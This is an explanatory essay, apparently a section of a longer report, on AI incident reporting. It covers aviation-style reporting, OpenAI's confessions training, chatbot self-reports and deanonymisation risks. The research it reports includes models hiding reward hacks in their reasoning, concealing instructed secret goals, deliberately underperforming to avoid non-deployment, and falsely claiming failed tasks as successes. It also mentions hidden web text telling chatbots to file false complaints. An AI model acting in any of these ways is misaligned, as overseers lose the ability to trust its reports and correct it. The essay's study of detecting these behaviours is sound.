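Other parts of ASRS would suit ordinary users well and need no change in the law. AI companies could easily issue a stamped receipt for every completed form. NASA's analysts remove a reporter's name only after they have had a chance to phone the reporter, a practice also worth copying. Removing a name protects a chatbot user less than it protects a pilot, though, because the conversation itself may mention an illness, an employer or a child's school.

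A newsletter could give users some of the motivation to report that pilots get from immunity. For example, it could tell parents that 12 people reported a wrong dose and that the developer corrected it.

AI developers would find it harder to copy ASRS's practice of having two experts read every report. ASRS received about 2,040 reports a week in 2023. If a chatbot had 100 million weekly users and one in 10,000 of them filed a report each week, its developer would receive 10,000 reports a week, nearly five times as many. Most would concern matters outside any one analyst's expertise, because chatbots answer questions on subjects as different as medicines, elections and tax.

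Wei and Heim doubt that the FAA's voluntary programmes are the right model for AI. Developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details, and the industry has almost no unions to help run a programme like ASAP. The FAA also works closely with airlines, and a similar relationship with AI companies could leave the regulator serving the industry's interests. They instead propose several channels for different groups, including one from users to companies.

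Gailmard and colleagues are more hopeful about using existing reporting systems. They would send AI failures in medical devices to the FDA and those in aviation to ASRS, with cross-references for other agencies. This makes sense for an AI system built into a heart monitor, but less for a general chatbot that answers questions about both medicine doses and voting deadlines. They accept that a reporting system is limited by how well its reporters recognise an event. Their remedies are clear criteria, easy-to-use forms, and duties that increase with the reporter's expertise. Clear criteria would help a parent decide what to do about a known error, but the parent would still not know from them that 15 ml is too much. The model might catch some of the errors that the parent misses, provided its training does not penalise admissions (see the next section).

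The FDA's way of finding signals may carry over to AI better than anything in ASRS, because it was built for reporters who are unsure of the cause. A developer also has an advantage over the FDA, since it can count the conversations that led to no complaint. Suppose complaints about children's medicines rise from 10 to 40 per 100,000 conversations about them after an update. No single complaint proves that the update is at fault, but the fourfold increase is a good reason to check the doses the model gives against the package labels. This method would miss new errors so plausible that no parent noticed them, because the rate would stay at 10.

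## Whether a chatbot can recognise its own errors

Suppose the pharmacy has instructed its chat assistant to end every answer about dosage with advice to check the package. In the sample report, the assistant recommended 15 ml for a two-year-old and gave no such advice, so its answer would contain two errors. The model could detect the missing advice just by comparing its answer with the instruction, since both are in the text it can read. But it could detect the wrong dose only if it had learned the right one or had some sign that its figure was unreliable.

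A model can be good at recognising its own misconduct, such as breaking an instruction or taking a shortcut, and still miss many of its false statements. Even a model that recognises an error may not mention it. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) treats knowing about an error, finding it, admitting it and correcting it as distinct abilities.

### Why guessing pays

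Many tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model reliably answers 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it answers "I don't know" to the other 40. Guessing raises its average score to 70 but also produces an average of 30 false statements. A developer who compares models by score alone will prefer the one that guesses.

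OpenAI published research on this incentive in September 2025. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) summarises one finding from that research, that some datasets reward a confident guess more than an honest admission of uncertainty. Reinforcement learning can encourage guessing just as a test can, because a lucky guess earns a reward and the next update then makes guessing more likely.

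One remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs c points and the model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns on average:

p − c(1 − p)

Suppose a model scores 1 point for a right answer, loses c points for a wrong one and gets zero for "I don't know". If its chance of being right is p, answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when p is greater than c ÷ (1 + c). With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. With a penalty of 9 points, it should answer only if it has more than a 90% chance of being right. A developer might want the higher penalty for medicine doses and the lower one for film trivia. But the penalty works only if the model can estimate p reasonably well, and a very high penalty would make it withhold many correct answers.

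### Confidence and repeated answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and these probabilities give some indication of how doubtful an answer is. An answer of "15" is more doubtful if "5" was almost as probable than if "15" was far more probable. The company's software can read these probabilities, but they are harder to interpret in a long answer, because a low probability may only mean that the model could have phrased the same fact in several ways.

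Software can also prompt the model to state its confidence. The reply is useful if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the statements it rates at 80% confidence are true. But the reply is generated text too, and training that rewards a confident tone could inflate the number.

A third method is to ask the same question several times in separate chats and compare the answers by meaning, so that "5 ml" and "one teaspoon" count as the same. Facts that the model has learned well tend to come back unchanged, while invented details tend to vary. The parent in the sample report did this by hand and got 15 ml in two of 10 new chats. Suppose the other eight chats gave 5 ml. One measure of disagreement is entropy, which is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they split evenly between two:

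−(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) ≈ 0.72

The app could hold back any dose with a score that high, or add a warning.

Producing ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as producing one, but three extra answers would usually be enough here. If the parent's chat gave the wrong dose of 15 ml, there is a 99% chance that at least one of three further answers would differ. However, a parent who received the correct 5 ml would have a 49% chance of seeing a false warning, because at least one of the three extra answers might be 15 ml.

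This method misses errors that the model makes consistently. For *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) collected some of these from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, by picking questions that the model got wrong in all 10 attempts, with the same false answer at least 70% of the time. A program that compared those answers would find that most of them agreed and might pass the false one as reliable. If the pharmacy's model had learned 15 ml from a mistake copied across many websites, the parent might have got 15 ml in all 10 chats.

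On high-school questions, by contrast, Li and colleagues measured 99% accuracy when they asked the model whether its previous answer was true. Detection rates therefore depend heavily on the questions, and a rate measured on school subjects is little guide to how well a model detects its errors about children's medicines.

If the model finds the product's label by searching, it can compare the dose listed there with the one it gave. This makes the wrong dose about as easy to notice as the missing advice, provided the label is for the same product and strength.

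### OpenAI's confessions

In December 2025, OpenAI published a method for getting a model to report its own misconduct, which it calls confessions. Its researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, one of the company's models from that year, to produce a second output about its answer:

1. The model answers the user as usual.
2. A system message, which comes from the company's software and not from the user, asks for a confession about that answer.
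3. The model lists all the instructions and goals that the answer should have met, including unstated ones, and assesses whether it met them. It also lists uncertainties and difficult judgement calls.
4. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for completeness, accuracy and coverage of uncertainties. This score has no effect on the reward for the answer.

Training still rewards the answer for qualities such as correctness, style, helpfulness and safety, but it rewards the confession only for honesty, so admitting to a shortcut does not reduce the model's reward.

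In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef who is trying a new sport, with sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but not all the counts were right. In its confession, it listed the word counts as an instruction it had failed to follow, an error it could find just by counting.

A confession goes to the company rather than the user, so it is closer to a self-report than to an admission. But the company has to request it, and a person or an automated system has to read it. The method alone would not have made ChatGPT's assurances to Allan Brooks true.

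### A tip line with no penalty

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the method to an anonymous tip line on which the model can report itself. Unlike a person who calls a real tip line, the model is rewarded for the tip and keeps whatever it gained by misbehaving. This is more generous than the protection for pilots who report incidents to NASA, which does not cover deliberate violations.

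Removing the penalty takes away the model's incentive to lie, but it doesn't explain why the model would tell the truth. Barak and colleagues argue that the truth is usually easier to produce than a convincing lie. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick that fools the tests works 50% of the time. Training will then favour the trick. When the model is asked to confess, a false denial might also fool the judge half the time. But an honest confession can point to the line of code that cheats, and the judge can easily check it. If the judge accepts such confessions more than half the time, they earn more reward than false denials.

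OpenAI's researchers tried this with a judge that was bad at counting words, and used it to score both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge with false word counts like those in the chef's letter, so the judge caught fewer and fewer failures in the answers. Meanwhile, the confessions became more accurate, and by the end of training the model confessed to nearly 100% of its failures.

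### What the 4.4% measures

OpenAI also ran the model through tests that tempt it to misbehave and reported that, on average, it misbehaved without confessing in only 4.4% of cases. Quartz took this to mean that the model fails to confess about 4.4% of the time when it breaks the rules. But the figure is a share of all answers, including those in which the model did nothing wrong:

unconfessed share of all answers = share with misbehaviour × share of those without a confession

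Suppose a model misbehaves in 8 of 100 answers and confesses to 4 of those 8. The share of all answers with unconfessed misbehaviour is 4%, even though the model failed to confess in half of the cases where it misbehaved. A model that misbehaves in 80 of 100 answers and confesses to 76 has the same 4% share, but it failed to confess in only one case in 20.

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the researchers ran 12 evaluations, which covered following instructions, resisting jailbreaks, giving accurate answers and handling an impossible task (writing a program that takes essentially no time to run). The model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour in 11 of them, but to less than half in the twelfth. A low average rate of unconfessed misbehaviour across all 12 can hide that result.

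Five of the evaluations tested for hallucinations, with these results as shares of all answers:

| | The model confessed to a hallucination | It did not |
|---|---|---|
| It had hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| It had not hallucinated | 11% | 42.2% |

The published shares add up to only 95.3%, so rates calculated from them are approximate. The model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations, but it also confessed to a hallucination in about 21% of the answers that had none. Precision, the share of flagged answers that did contain a hallucination, was about 78%.

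A rate of 93% is surprisingly high for a model that had just stated these falsehoods as fact. The model probably had signs of doubt that it left out of its answer but included in its confession, because the confession earns points for listing uncertainties. OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model had not noticed. A model that consistently gives the same wrong dose would probably fail to confess it.

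Precision would also be much lower in ordinary use, because these evaluations are designed to provoke hallucinations, and about two in five answers contained one. In the election test described earlier, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. If the model caught 93% of those and wrongly flagged 21% of the correct answers, only about one flag in five would mark a real error.

### Objections to trusting a confession

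A confession is generated text, like the answer, and nobody can yet fully check it against the process inside the model that produced the answer. This objection applies to anything a model writes about itself, but it is weaker when the confession can be checked against other evidence, as with the chef's word counts or a program that cheats on its tests. For the dose, that evidence would be the package label, and a company that checks every dose against the label has little need for a confession.

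It is also unclear whether the training made the model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before the training, and in the evaluations it had no obvious reason to conceal anything afterwards. OpenAI's researchers said they found no deliberate omissions in the untrained model's confessions either. The training may therefore have made the confessions more thorough without changing how honest they were.

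Barak and colleagues offer some evidence that the improvement is real. They compared confessions from before and after a newer round of training, using a separate judge that had a definition of the specific misbehaviour in each test. When the model had misbehaved, the later version more often named the misbehaviour as a failure to meet an objective, and less often wrote that it was unsure. Confessions seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model learns that the company will not deploy it if it scores above 50%, which gives it a reason to answer badly on purpose. In many of the later confessions on this test, the model acknowledged the wrong answers but not the reason for them.

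The word-count experiment is a better answer to the doubt about honesty, because its training rewarded cheating. But OpenAI did not repeat it without the confession training, so it's hard to know how much that training contributed. A developer looking for wrong doses may not care whether the model became more honest or more thorough, but the difference would matter with a model that had something to gain by hiding its errors.

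The argument that truth is easier than lying is weakest when the confession reports no problem. A judge can quickly check an admission that names one fault, but it has to examine the whole answer to check "I followed every instruction". A more capable model might also get better at predicting which omissions the judge will miss. The argument therefore applies much better to blatant cheating than to a subtle error in a long answer.

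Developers can also look for misconduct in the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Barak and colleagues consider the two methods complementary. Written reasoning may reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about and that a confession with a fixed structure might miss, but confessions still worked in tests where the model wrote no reasoning. In an initial comparison, a monitoring program often did worse with confessions than with the reasoning, though many of the tests were for the influence of a hint or a bias rather than for misconduct.

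The Center for AI Safety's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* warns that confessions could lose their value if developers use them to train away bad behaviour. Such training rewards a model for confessing less as well as for behaving well.

### Google's accidental penalty

Google saw a version of this problem in written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacks, which are ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly, accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well.

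Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that the model's reasoning left 11.2% of reward hacks unmentioned at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

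If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of hacks the model did not mention roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46 for every 100 hacks at the start. In a comparable run without the penalty on visible reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the change. The run was small and not part of any production model. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

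Training on user ratings could penalise admissions in the same way if parents prefer a confident figure to "I'm not certain about this dose".

### Teaching a model to admit factual mistakes

Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, directly on examples of admitting false answers. They wrote 385 high-school questions in 12 subjects, each with a correct and a false answer, and used each answer in a separate example, for 770 in total. In each example, the model gave the answer, the user asked whether it was true, and the model replied honestly. The model learned from the first answers as well as the honest replies, so it also learned to sometimes give false answers.

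The researchers then tested whether the admissions would carry over to something more serious. They gave the model ordinary tasks, each with an added goal that they told it to keep secret. In one, it had to book flights for visitors using only American Airlines, even though that cost far more. In another, it acted as a tutor and had to get a suspicious link to the student. Afterwards, they asked it whether it had any hidden goals.

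They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of real problems that a method finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The untrained model always denied having a secret goal, so it scored 0. The trained model scored 0.98 on average, and it almost never claimed to have a secret goal when it had none. When questioned further, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task, while the untrained model revealed none.

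The carry-over depended on how the model came to make its mistakes. When the researchers trained it only on the admissions and supplied the false answers themselves, it revealed no details of its secret goals in any task. The carry-over also depended on what the model took to be true. Using the Humanity's Last Exam questions that the model consistently got wrong, they trained one version to call its usual answer false and the correct answer true, and the carry-over mostly disappeared. Much of it returned in another version trained to do the reverse, so that its admissions matched its usual answers but not the facts.

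The training therefore seems to teach a model to report what it takes to be true, which helps only if the model is correct. If the pharmacy's model consistently gives 15 ml, this training would lead it to tell the parent, honestly, that 15 ml is correct.

As a side effect, the trained model followed system instructions less often when they conflicted with a user's request (61% of the time, down from 72%). Some of its openness about secret goals may therefore have been disobedience, though the researchers think this was probably not the main cause. The model still pursued those goals as successfully as before. All of the goals came from written instructions, and a model might be less able to describe a goal it had picked up during training.

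### Twenty training runs with different admission rates

Developers may also want to know whether a model that has learned to admit failures will keep doing so after further training. Feng and colleagues studied this mainly with Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. A program can check with certainty whether each attempt failed.

For their main experiment, the researchers used examples to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to report failed attempts. They then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions. They repeated this second stage 20 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the puzzles and the randomness in the model's answers.

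The 20 resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles and admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. The standard deviation of their admission rates was 3.9 times that of their solve rates. On average, they admitted 63% of their failures, slightly below the original model's 68% before reinforcement learning, and half of them admitted more than the original had. The training therefore made admissions unpredictable but did not suppress them in general.

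Very small changes could produce large differences in the admission rate. In one experiment, the researchers kept the same seed and changed only how the computer split up its calculations, which affects rounding but not the mathematics. The admission rate still ranged from 19% to 85%. In another, they continued a training run from its midpoint ten times, with different random answers each time. In the most extreme of eight such tests, the final admission rates ranged from 11% to 88%.

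Feng and colleagues attribute this spread to training that only loosely specifies the behaviour. They got a similar spread with a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question." Its frequency after training ranged from 0 to 90% when nothing in the prompt determined whether it should appear. When a marker in the prompt did, all 20 models followed the rule perfectly halfway through training, and 19 still did at the end.

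Recognising the failure was not always the obstacle to admitting it. When the researchers inserted a message saying that a checker had found the attempt incorrect, the models did not admit the failure more consistently. Supplying the first few words of a failure report had a larger effect. When a model said nothing, the experiment can't show whether it missed its error or recognised it without reporting it.

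The researchers reduced the variation by adding a penalty for drifting from the model's original behaviour when its solution was wrong. This cut the standard deviation of the admission rate from 0.189 to 0.089, though the model also solved somewhat fewer puzzles. In a larger version of Qwen, with 7 billion parameters, the share of failures that the model falsely claimed as successes fell from 27% to 14%, and the share it did not mention fell from 21% to 2%. A developer could also reward admissions directly, as OpenAI does with confessions, but a reward cannot strengthen a behaviour that no longer appears in the model's answers.

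These results come from small models solving puzzles and do not show how common the problem is in commercial chatbots. Smaller experiments with two other model families, Gemma and Phi, did not find the same large spread. Even so, a company should not assume that an updated chatbot admits errors as often as the previous version just because it is equally accurate. Before releasing the update, the company could give both versions questions they are known to get wrong and count how often each admits its error.

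## Whether and how a chatbot should send reports itself

A chatbot's admission stays in the conversation unless someone or something passes it on. In the sample report, the parent did this by saving screenshots, asking the question in ten new chats and writing to two companies. A chatbot with a reporting tool could do part of that work in seconds. But it would also send part of a conversation about a sick child to a company's staff, possibly without the parent knowing.

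### A coding assistant that drafts reports on its own mistakes

Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers, already has such a tool, called SendFeedback. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model uses it to draft a report when a command keeps failing, when it cannot help with a request, or when it has made a mistake that the user points out or the model notices. It also drafts one when the user asks it to file feedback, as Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT to do.

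The model cannot send the draft. Claude Code saves it on the user's machine and shows a card with its title, and the user can review it, send it as written or dismiss it. The software adds to the report the version of Claude Code, the operating system, the model and the IDs of recent requests to Anthropic's servers. A user who sends the draft from the list of saved drafts gets a receipt ID, but the documentation includes no promise of a reply.

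The report can also include the whole conversation. A user who sends the draft straight from the card never sends the conversation, but "Send transcript" is usually already set to yes for a user who opens the draft to read it first. More careful users are therefore more likely to share everything. Still, having a choice is an improvement, since Anthropic stated in an older version of its data policy that a bug report carried the full conversation history, including the user's code.

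The tool drew complaints in December 2026. *Claude Code Spends Your Tokens Writing Bug Reports About Itself* (Faisal, 2026) describes a developer's widely shared post objecting that the drafts use up the customer's tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill for. The function had been on by default since late August, and a mix-up over internet addresses was enough to trigger a draft. *Claude Code verbraucht Tokens der Nutzer für eigene Fehlerberichte* (Sharma) adds that the sending process has raised privacy concerns, although nothing leaves the machine without the user's consent. Each draft costs pennies, and Anthropic could settle the complaint about tokens by not charging for them. Whether the tool should be on by default is a harder question, because if people had to find it and switch it on, it would miss most of the errors it was built to catch.

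Some smaller software companies collect reports from other developers' models. Sanity's *How to get product feedback from agents* explains that the company had to give agents a feedback tool and also tell them when to use it. It did this in the tool's description, the instructions that open each session and error messages. Google Cloud's *Provide Gemini Code Assist feedback* describes a more traditional arrangement for Google's own coding assistant, in which the user fills in a form or survey.

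Programming is an easy place to start because, unlike a wrong dose, a failed command produces an error message that the model can read.

### What a self-report would add

In the first section's example, 1,000 users received a false answer and ten of them wrote to the developer. If the chatbot recognised and reported only one in 20 of those errors, the developer would get another 50 reports. Many would probably concern errors the users had missed, such as a dose that contradicts a web page the chatbot opened later in the conversation.

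Self-reports could also record near misses. A parent who corrects a chatbot by writing "the package says 5 ml" gets an apology and probably closes the app without filling in a form. But the conversation contains the wrong figure, the right one and the source of the correction, which is most of what an engineer needs to start looking for the cause.

The sample report listed the model version, settings and tool calls as "unknown". The company's software can fill in these fields automatically, as Claude Code does with some of them, and should do so instead of asking the model, which may be wrong about its own version.

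A draft would help people who don't know how to describe a technical problem. Sidhu and colleagues found little work on how to support voluntary reports from the public, including people with limited technical knowledge. A chatbot could put the question, the answer and the correction in the right fields, and the parent could add what happened to the child.

These benefits all depend on the model recognising the error, so a false dose that it gives consistently would still go unreported.

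### Objections, and how good the replies are

Privacy is the most obvious objection to a chatbot sending reports itself. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages from ChatGPT histories donated by users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A report on a wrong dose could easily include such information.

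The best reply is that the developer usually has the conversation already. When someone uses an ordinary consumer chatbot, a self-report changes who reads the text and how long the company keeps it, but not whether the company receives it. Those changes still matter, because someone who talks to a chatbot about depression may accept that a server stores the conversation but not want an employee to read it. The reply fails completely if the report goes to an outside body or the model runs on the user's own computer.

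Business customers may have contracts that forbid such reports. A law firm or hospital, for example, may have bought a service on the condition that the developer stores nothing. Anthropic therefore leaves the SendFeedback tool out of sessions for organisations with zero data retention, and for those with its configuration for HIPAA, the US law on health data. It also leaves the tool out when customers reach Claude through another company's cloud. This respects the contracts, but it removes the tool from hospitals, where a report of an error about drug interactions might matter most. A better solution would be to send such reports to the hospital's own safety staff, who can decide what to pass on.

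Companies may also worry that a self-report creates legal evidence, since it is a dated record that their own product identified an error. If the same error injures someone a month later, the family's lawyer will ask why nobody acted. People can already ask the same question about Allan Brooks's messages to OpenAI's support team, and they could ask it more pointedly about a self-report that names the error.

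Even without self-reports, a company still has the conversation logs, and a court may order it to produce them. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying of sensitive chats in a lawsuit, "we could be required to produce that." A record of unanswered reports worries the company's lawyers, but it is useful to everyone else because it gives the company a reason to answer them. Lawmakers could protect voluntary reports, as aviation does, while leaving the underlying logs available to an injured family. Without some protection, a company might decide that it is safer not to have a reporting tool.

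The user has a legal interest too. Someone who mentions taking a relative's prescription tablets has put that in writing, and a report may preserve it for years after they delete the chat.

Another worry is that users will trust unflagged answers too much. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, warn that people tend to trust automated systems without checking them enough, and may ignore flags that appear too often. The harm depends on how many errors users were catching before. Suppose a chatbot gives 50 wrong answers and ordinary users catch five, so 45 get through. If the chatbot flags 20 and users stop checking the rest, only 30 get through. A pharmacist who used to catch 35 would be worse off, because 30 would get through instead of 15. The risk is therefore greatest for experts, and the chatbot should never present the absence of a flag as a sign that it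 has checked the answer. A self-report that the user never sees cannot cause this problem, though it has others.

Finally, people could flood the channel with junk reports. A bored user could tell the chatbot to report the same answer 500 times, or a web page could contain hidden text instructing any chatbot that reads it to file a complaint about a competitor. Chan and colleagues add that attackers could use false reports to distract regulators from real incidents. A developer can handle this better than a regulator because it can check its logs to see whether the conversation took place, and it can count how many accounts reported a problem instead of how many reports arrived. Simple limits also help. Claude Code, for example, shows at most three cards in a session by default and keeps no more than ten drafts. Sorting large numbers of honest reports, many of them mistaken, is a harder problem,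 which the next section covers.

### Why a conversation without names is not anonymous

Making reports anonymous would weaken several of these objections, but deleting names doesn't always achieve that, because a combination of other details can identify a person. In a city of 500,000 people where one in 100 is a nurse, there are 5,000 nurses. If one in 50 of them has a two-year-old, 100 remain, and if one in 100 of those moved from Portugal last year, only one is left. This assumes that the three facts are unrelated. A parent could mention all three in a single message about a feverish child and a night shift.

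AI agents have made this kind of search cheap. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) picked out 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work, and used a model with web search to link six of them to specific publications. Some were theses, which have only one author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) also identified participants from these interviews, along with users of the technology forum Hacker News. This work would have taken a human investigator hours.

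Anthropic told Li that the participants had agreed to the release of their transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". A company that asks users to approve a self-report should tell them just as frankly, before they agree, how far its redaction protects their privacy.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) examined all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%), but could not confirm them because the data had no answer key. They therefore generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The best models named the right person in 47% to 48% of them.

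They then tested several defences on 143 of the interviews. After a program masked the names of people, places and organisations, at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of cases. The program changed only 0.42% of the characters and left most of the clues, which were in ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and a period of time. The figure doesn't apply to chatbot users in general, because the people all had a public presence online and the sample contained only interviews in which at least one model had already identified the person.

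More selective redaction worked better. Without any defence, the models identified the person in 75.1% of the 143 interviews on average. Masking names reduced this to 62.0%. Wen and Li also trained a small model to find identifying phrases. Deleting those phrases removed 2.64% of the text and reduced the average to 35.1%. In a medical report, though, some of the identifying phrases may be the ones an engineer needs. The child's age and weight help to identify the family, but without them nobody can tell whether the dose was wrong.

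Interviews are longer and richer than most chats. Pham and colleagues used real conversations, with a median length of around 50 words, to test whether an AI company could link an anonymous conversation to a known user's earlier chats. Their program converted each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looked for the closest match. It correctly linked at least one conversation for 50–75% of about 30 programmers, and for up to about 10% of ordinary chat users. Rewriting the text to disguise its style did little to prevent these matches.

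At that setting, the program also wrongly matched 10% of the people it had never seen. Given 1,000 known chat users and 1,000 strangers, it would correctly link up to about 100 users and mistake about 100 strangers for someone else. An ordinary user therefore has a fair chance of not being linked, and a smaller chance of being confused with someone who wrote something embarrassing. Anthropic states that it does not combine feedback from its thumbs buttons with a user's other conversations. That policy rules out this sort of matching, but the text of the chats would still make it possible.

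People are much easier to identify in a small group. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), an agent searched ChatGPT logs from at most 12 people and correctly named one of them, although names, e-mail addresses and file paths were masked. A report that names only a small pharmacy might leave about as many candidates.

Even a conversation that nobody can link to a person may reveal traits of whoever wrote it. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which users stated facts such as their age, gender or religion, then had a model infer these traits from the rest. The model scored 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.51 for age group. It classified half the women as men, often because they had asked about technical subjects. A company that analysed "anonymous" reports by gender could therefore intrude on its users' privacy and also misidentify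 their gender.

### Choosing what to send, and to whom

Since redaction is unreliable, the safest protection is to send less text. The least revealing report would contain only the model version and a category, such as "children's medicine, dose withdrawn". A developer could count withdrawn answers from it, but not see which medicine was involved or what the parent had asked. A short extract with the question, the wrong answer and the correction would usually allow an engineer to repeat the test. The full transcript is occasionally necessary, for instance if the parent gave the syrup's strength ten messages earlier and the model failed to use it.

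If the report is an excerpt of the conversation, the software should copy the disputed answer word for word, because a summary by the model that made the error could repeat it. The model can still help remove private details. For example, ue-mcp, a set of software tools for AI agents, has instructions for the agent to remove anything specific to the user's project, and the user can review the text before the agent submits it.

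Who triggers a report should depend on how much it contains. A user who starts the report has clearly agreed to it and knows what happened after the error, but can report only what they notice. A chatbot that asks for permission can point out errors the user missed, but it interrupts them. Closing the request without answering should not count as a yes. If the chatbot sends reports without asking, they also cover the many people who ignore requests. Sending more than the category of problem this way is hard to justify unless users have agreed to it in advance.

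Asking for consent makes less sense when the user poses the danger. If a chatbot detects that it has just helped someone plan an attack, it would be absurd to ask that person for permission to report it. Companies already screen for such cases, and a self-report could go through the same process under the same rules.

Developers also have to decide whether the report should identify the user. Attaching the user's account makes follow-up easy but exposes the user most, while leaving out any identity protects the user better but rules out follow-up questions. A random code stored in the app would be a reasonable compromise, because the company could post a question under the code and the parent could answer without giving a name. The report should also state that a model wrote it. Otherwise a reviewer may mistake the model's guess about the cause for something the parent observed.

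Each possible recipient of a chatbot's reports has a drawback. The developer has an interest in playing down its model's faults. The user has chosen to deal with the deployer, but the deployer cannot retrain the model. An independent body could notice that three companies' chatbots give the same wrong dose, but sending it transcripts would spread private text further. For a pharmacy's app, it seems sensible to send the extract from the conversation to the pharmacy, let the pharmacy forward it to the developer, and give the independent body only counts of reports.

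The user should see what the report contains before it goes out, and get a case number from the system that receives it. Asking separately about the transcript is better than using one button for everything. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, asks users to rate a session and separately asks to look at its transcript.

If a chatbot has enough reason to tell the company that a dose may be wrong, it has enough reason to tell the parent giving it. This is true even though the chatbot will sometimes be wrong about having made an error, and a false alarm could make a parent doubt a correct dose.

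### Three designs for one wrong drug interaction

Suppose a user takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and asks whether ibuprofen is safe for back pain. The chatbot says it is. When the user asks how many tablets to take, the chatbot withdraws its first answer, explains that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, and advises the user to call a pharmacist or doctor. The table compares three ways of reporting the error.

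| | Button | Draft with consent | Automatic count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who triggers it | The user presses "Report this correction" | The chatbot writes a draft and the user approves it | The chatbot, without asking each time |
| What the developer receives | Whatever the user writes, with the conversation if the user attaches it | The question, both answers, the model version and whether the user took the ibuprofen | "Drug interaction, answer withdrawn" and the model version |
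| If the user closes the app at once | Nothing | Nothing | The count |
| What the user receives | A case number | A case number and a copy of the report | A general notice in the settings |
| Main weakness | Few people will press it | People tire of requests | Nobody can check which answer was right |

The button is the easiest option to defend, but it would probably collect the fewest reports, because the user has just received the right answer and may see no reason to report anything.

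The draft can include a question only the user can answer, such as "Did you take the ibuprofen?" The case is a near miss if the user didn't take it, but may be an incident if they did. In that case, the chatbot should advise the user to call someone before asking anything else about the report. The draft should quote the chatbot's original and revised answers without saying which is correct, because chatbots sometimes withdraw a true statement when a user objects to it.

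With the automatic count, the developer hears about every correction the chatbot makes, but learns little from each. To use invented numbers, if 1,000 users go through this exchange, perhaps 20 will press the button and 200 will approve a draft, while the count will rise by 1,000. The developer may need both the count and the drafts to understand a problem. For example, the count might show that corrections about drug interactions tripled after an update, and the 200 drafts might then show that most of the users had typed a brand name that the model failed to connect with ibuprofen.

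Combining the count and the draft therefore looks best for an ordinary consumer chatbot. The company should send the counts in daily batches, so that nobody can use an entry's timestamp to match it to a conversation, and should let users turn the counts off. If a hospital has bought zero data retention, even the count should stay inside the hospital unless the contract allows it to be sent out.

### Agents that report what they witness

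Chan and colleagues go further and propose that AI agents report incidents they witness as well as those they cause. For example, a parent's shopping agent might ask a pharmacy's agent about a syrup and get a dose that contradicts the label. The company behind the pharmacy's agent may see nothing unusual in its logs, but the shopping agent would have seen both doses and could report the difference.

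The proposal addresses a gap in monitoring. A company that monitors agent A cannot see what happens when agent A passes harmful instructions or infected code to agent B, which another company runs. It also cannot monitor an agent that someone runs on their own computer. The people and agents that deal with that agent may be the only witnesses. When Chan and colleagues wrote, existing reporting programmes were designed to take information only from humans.

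They say such a system would need tools for collecting information and filing reports, filters that pick out the valuable reports, and a way to analyse and answer them on a large scale. The tools are the most advanced of these. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to call a reporting tool when they covertly misbehave.

Filtering is harder when the reports come from strangers' agents, because an agent can write a convincing account of something that never happened. One remedy is to link each agent to a person or company responsible for it. A trusted organisation could keep the name private and reveal it only if a dispute required it. Another remedy is to require proof that a real person is behind each report, which would limit how many false reports an attacker could send. Neither helps much if the agent that caused the incident is anonymous,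 because the witness may then have nothing useful to tell an investigator.

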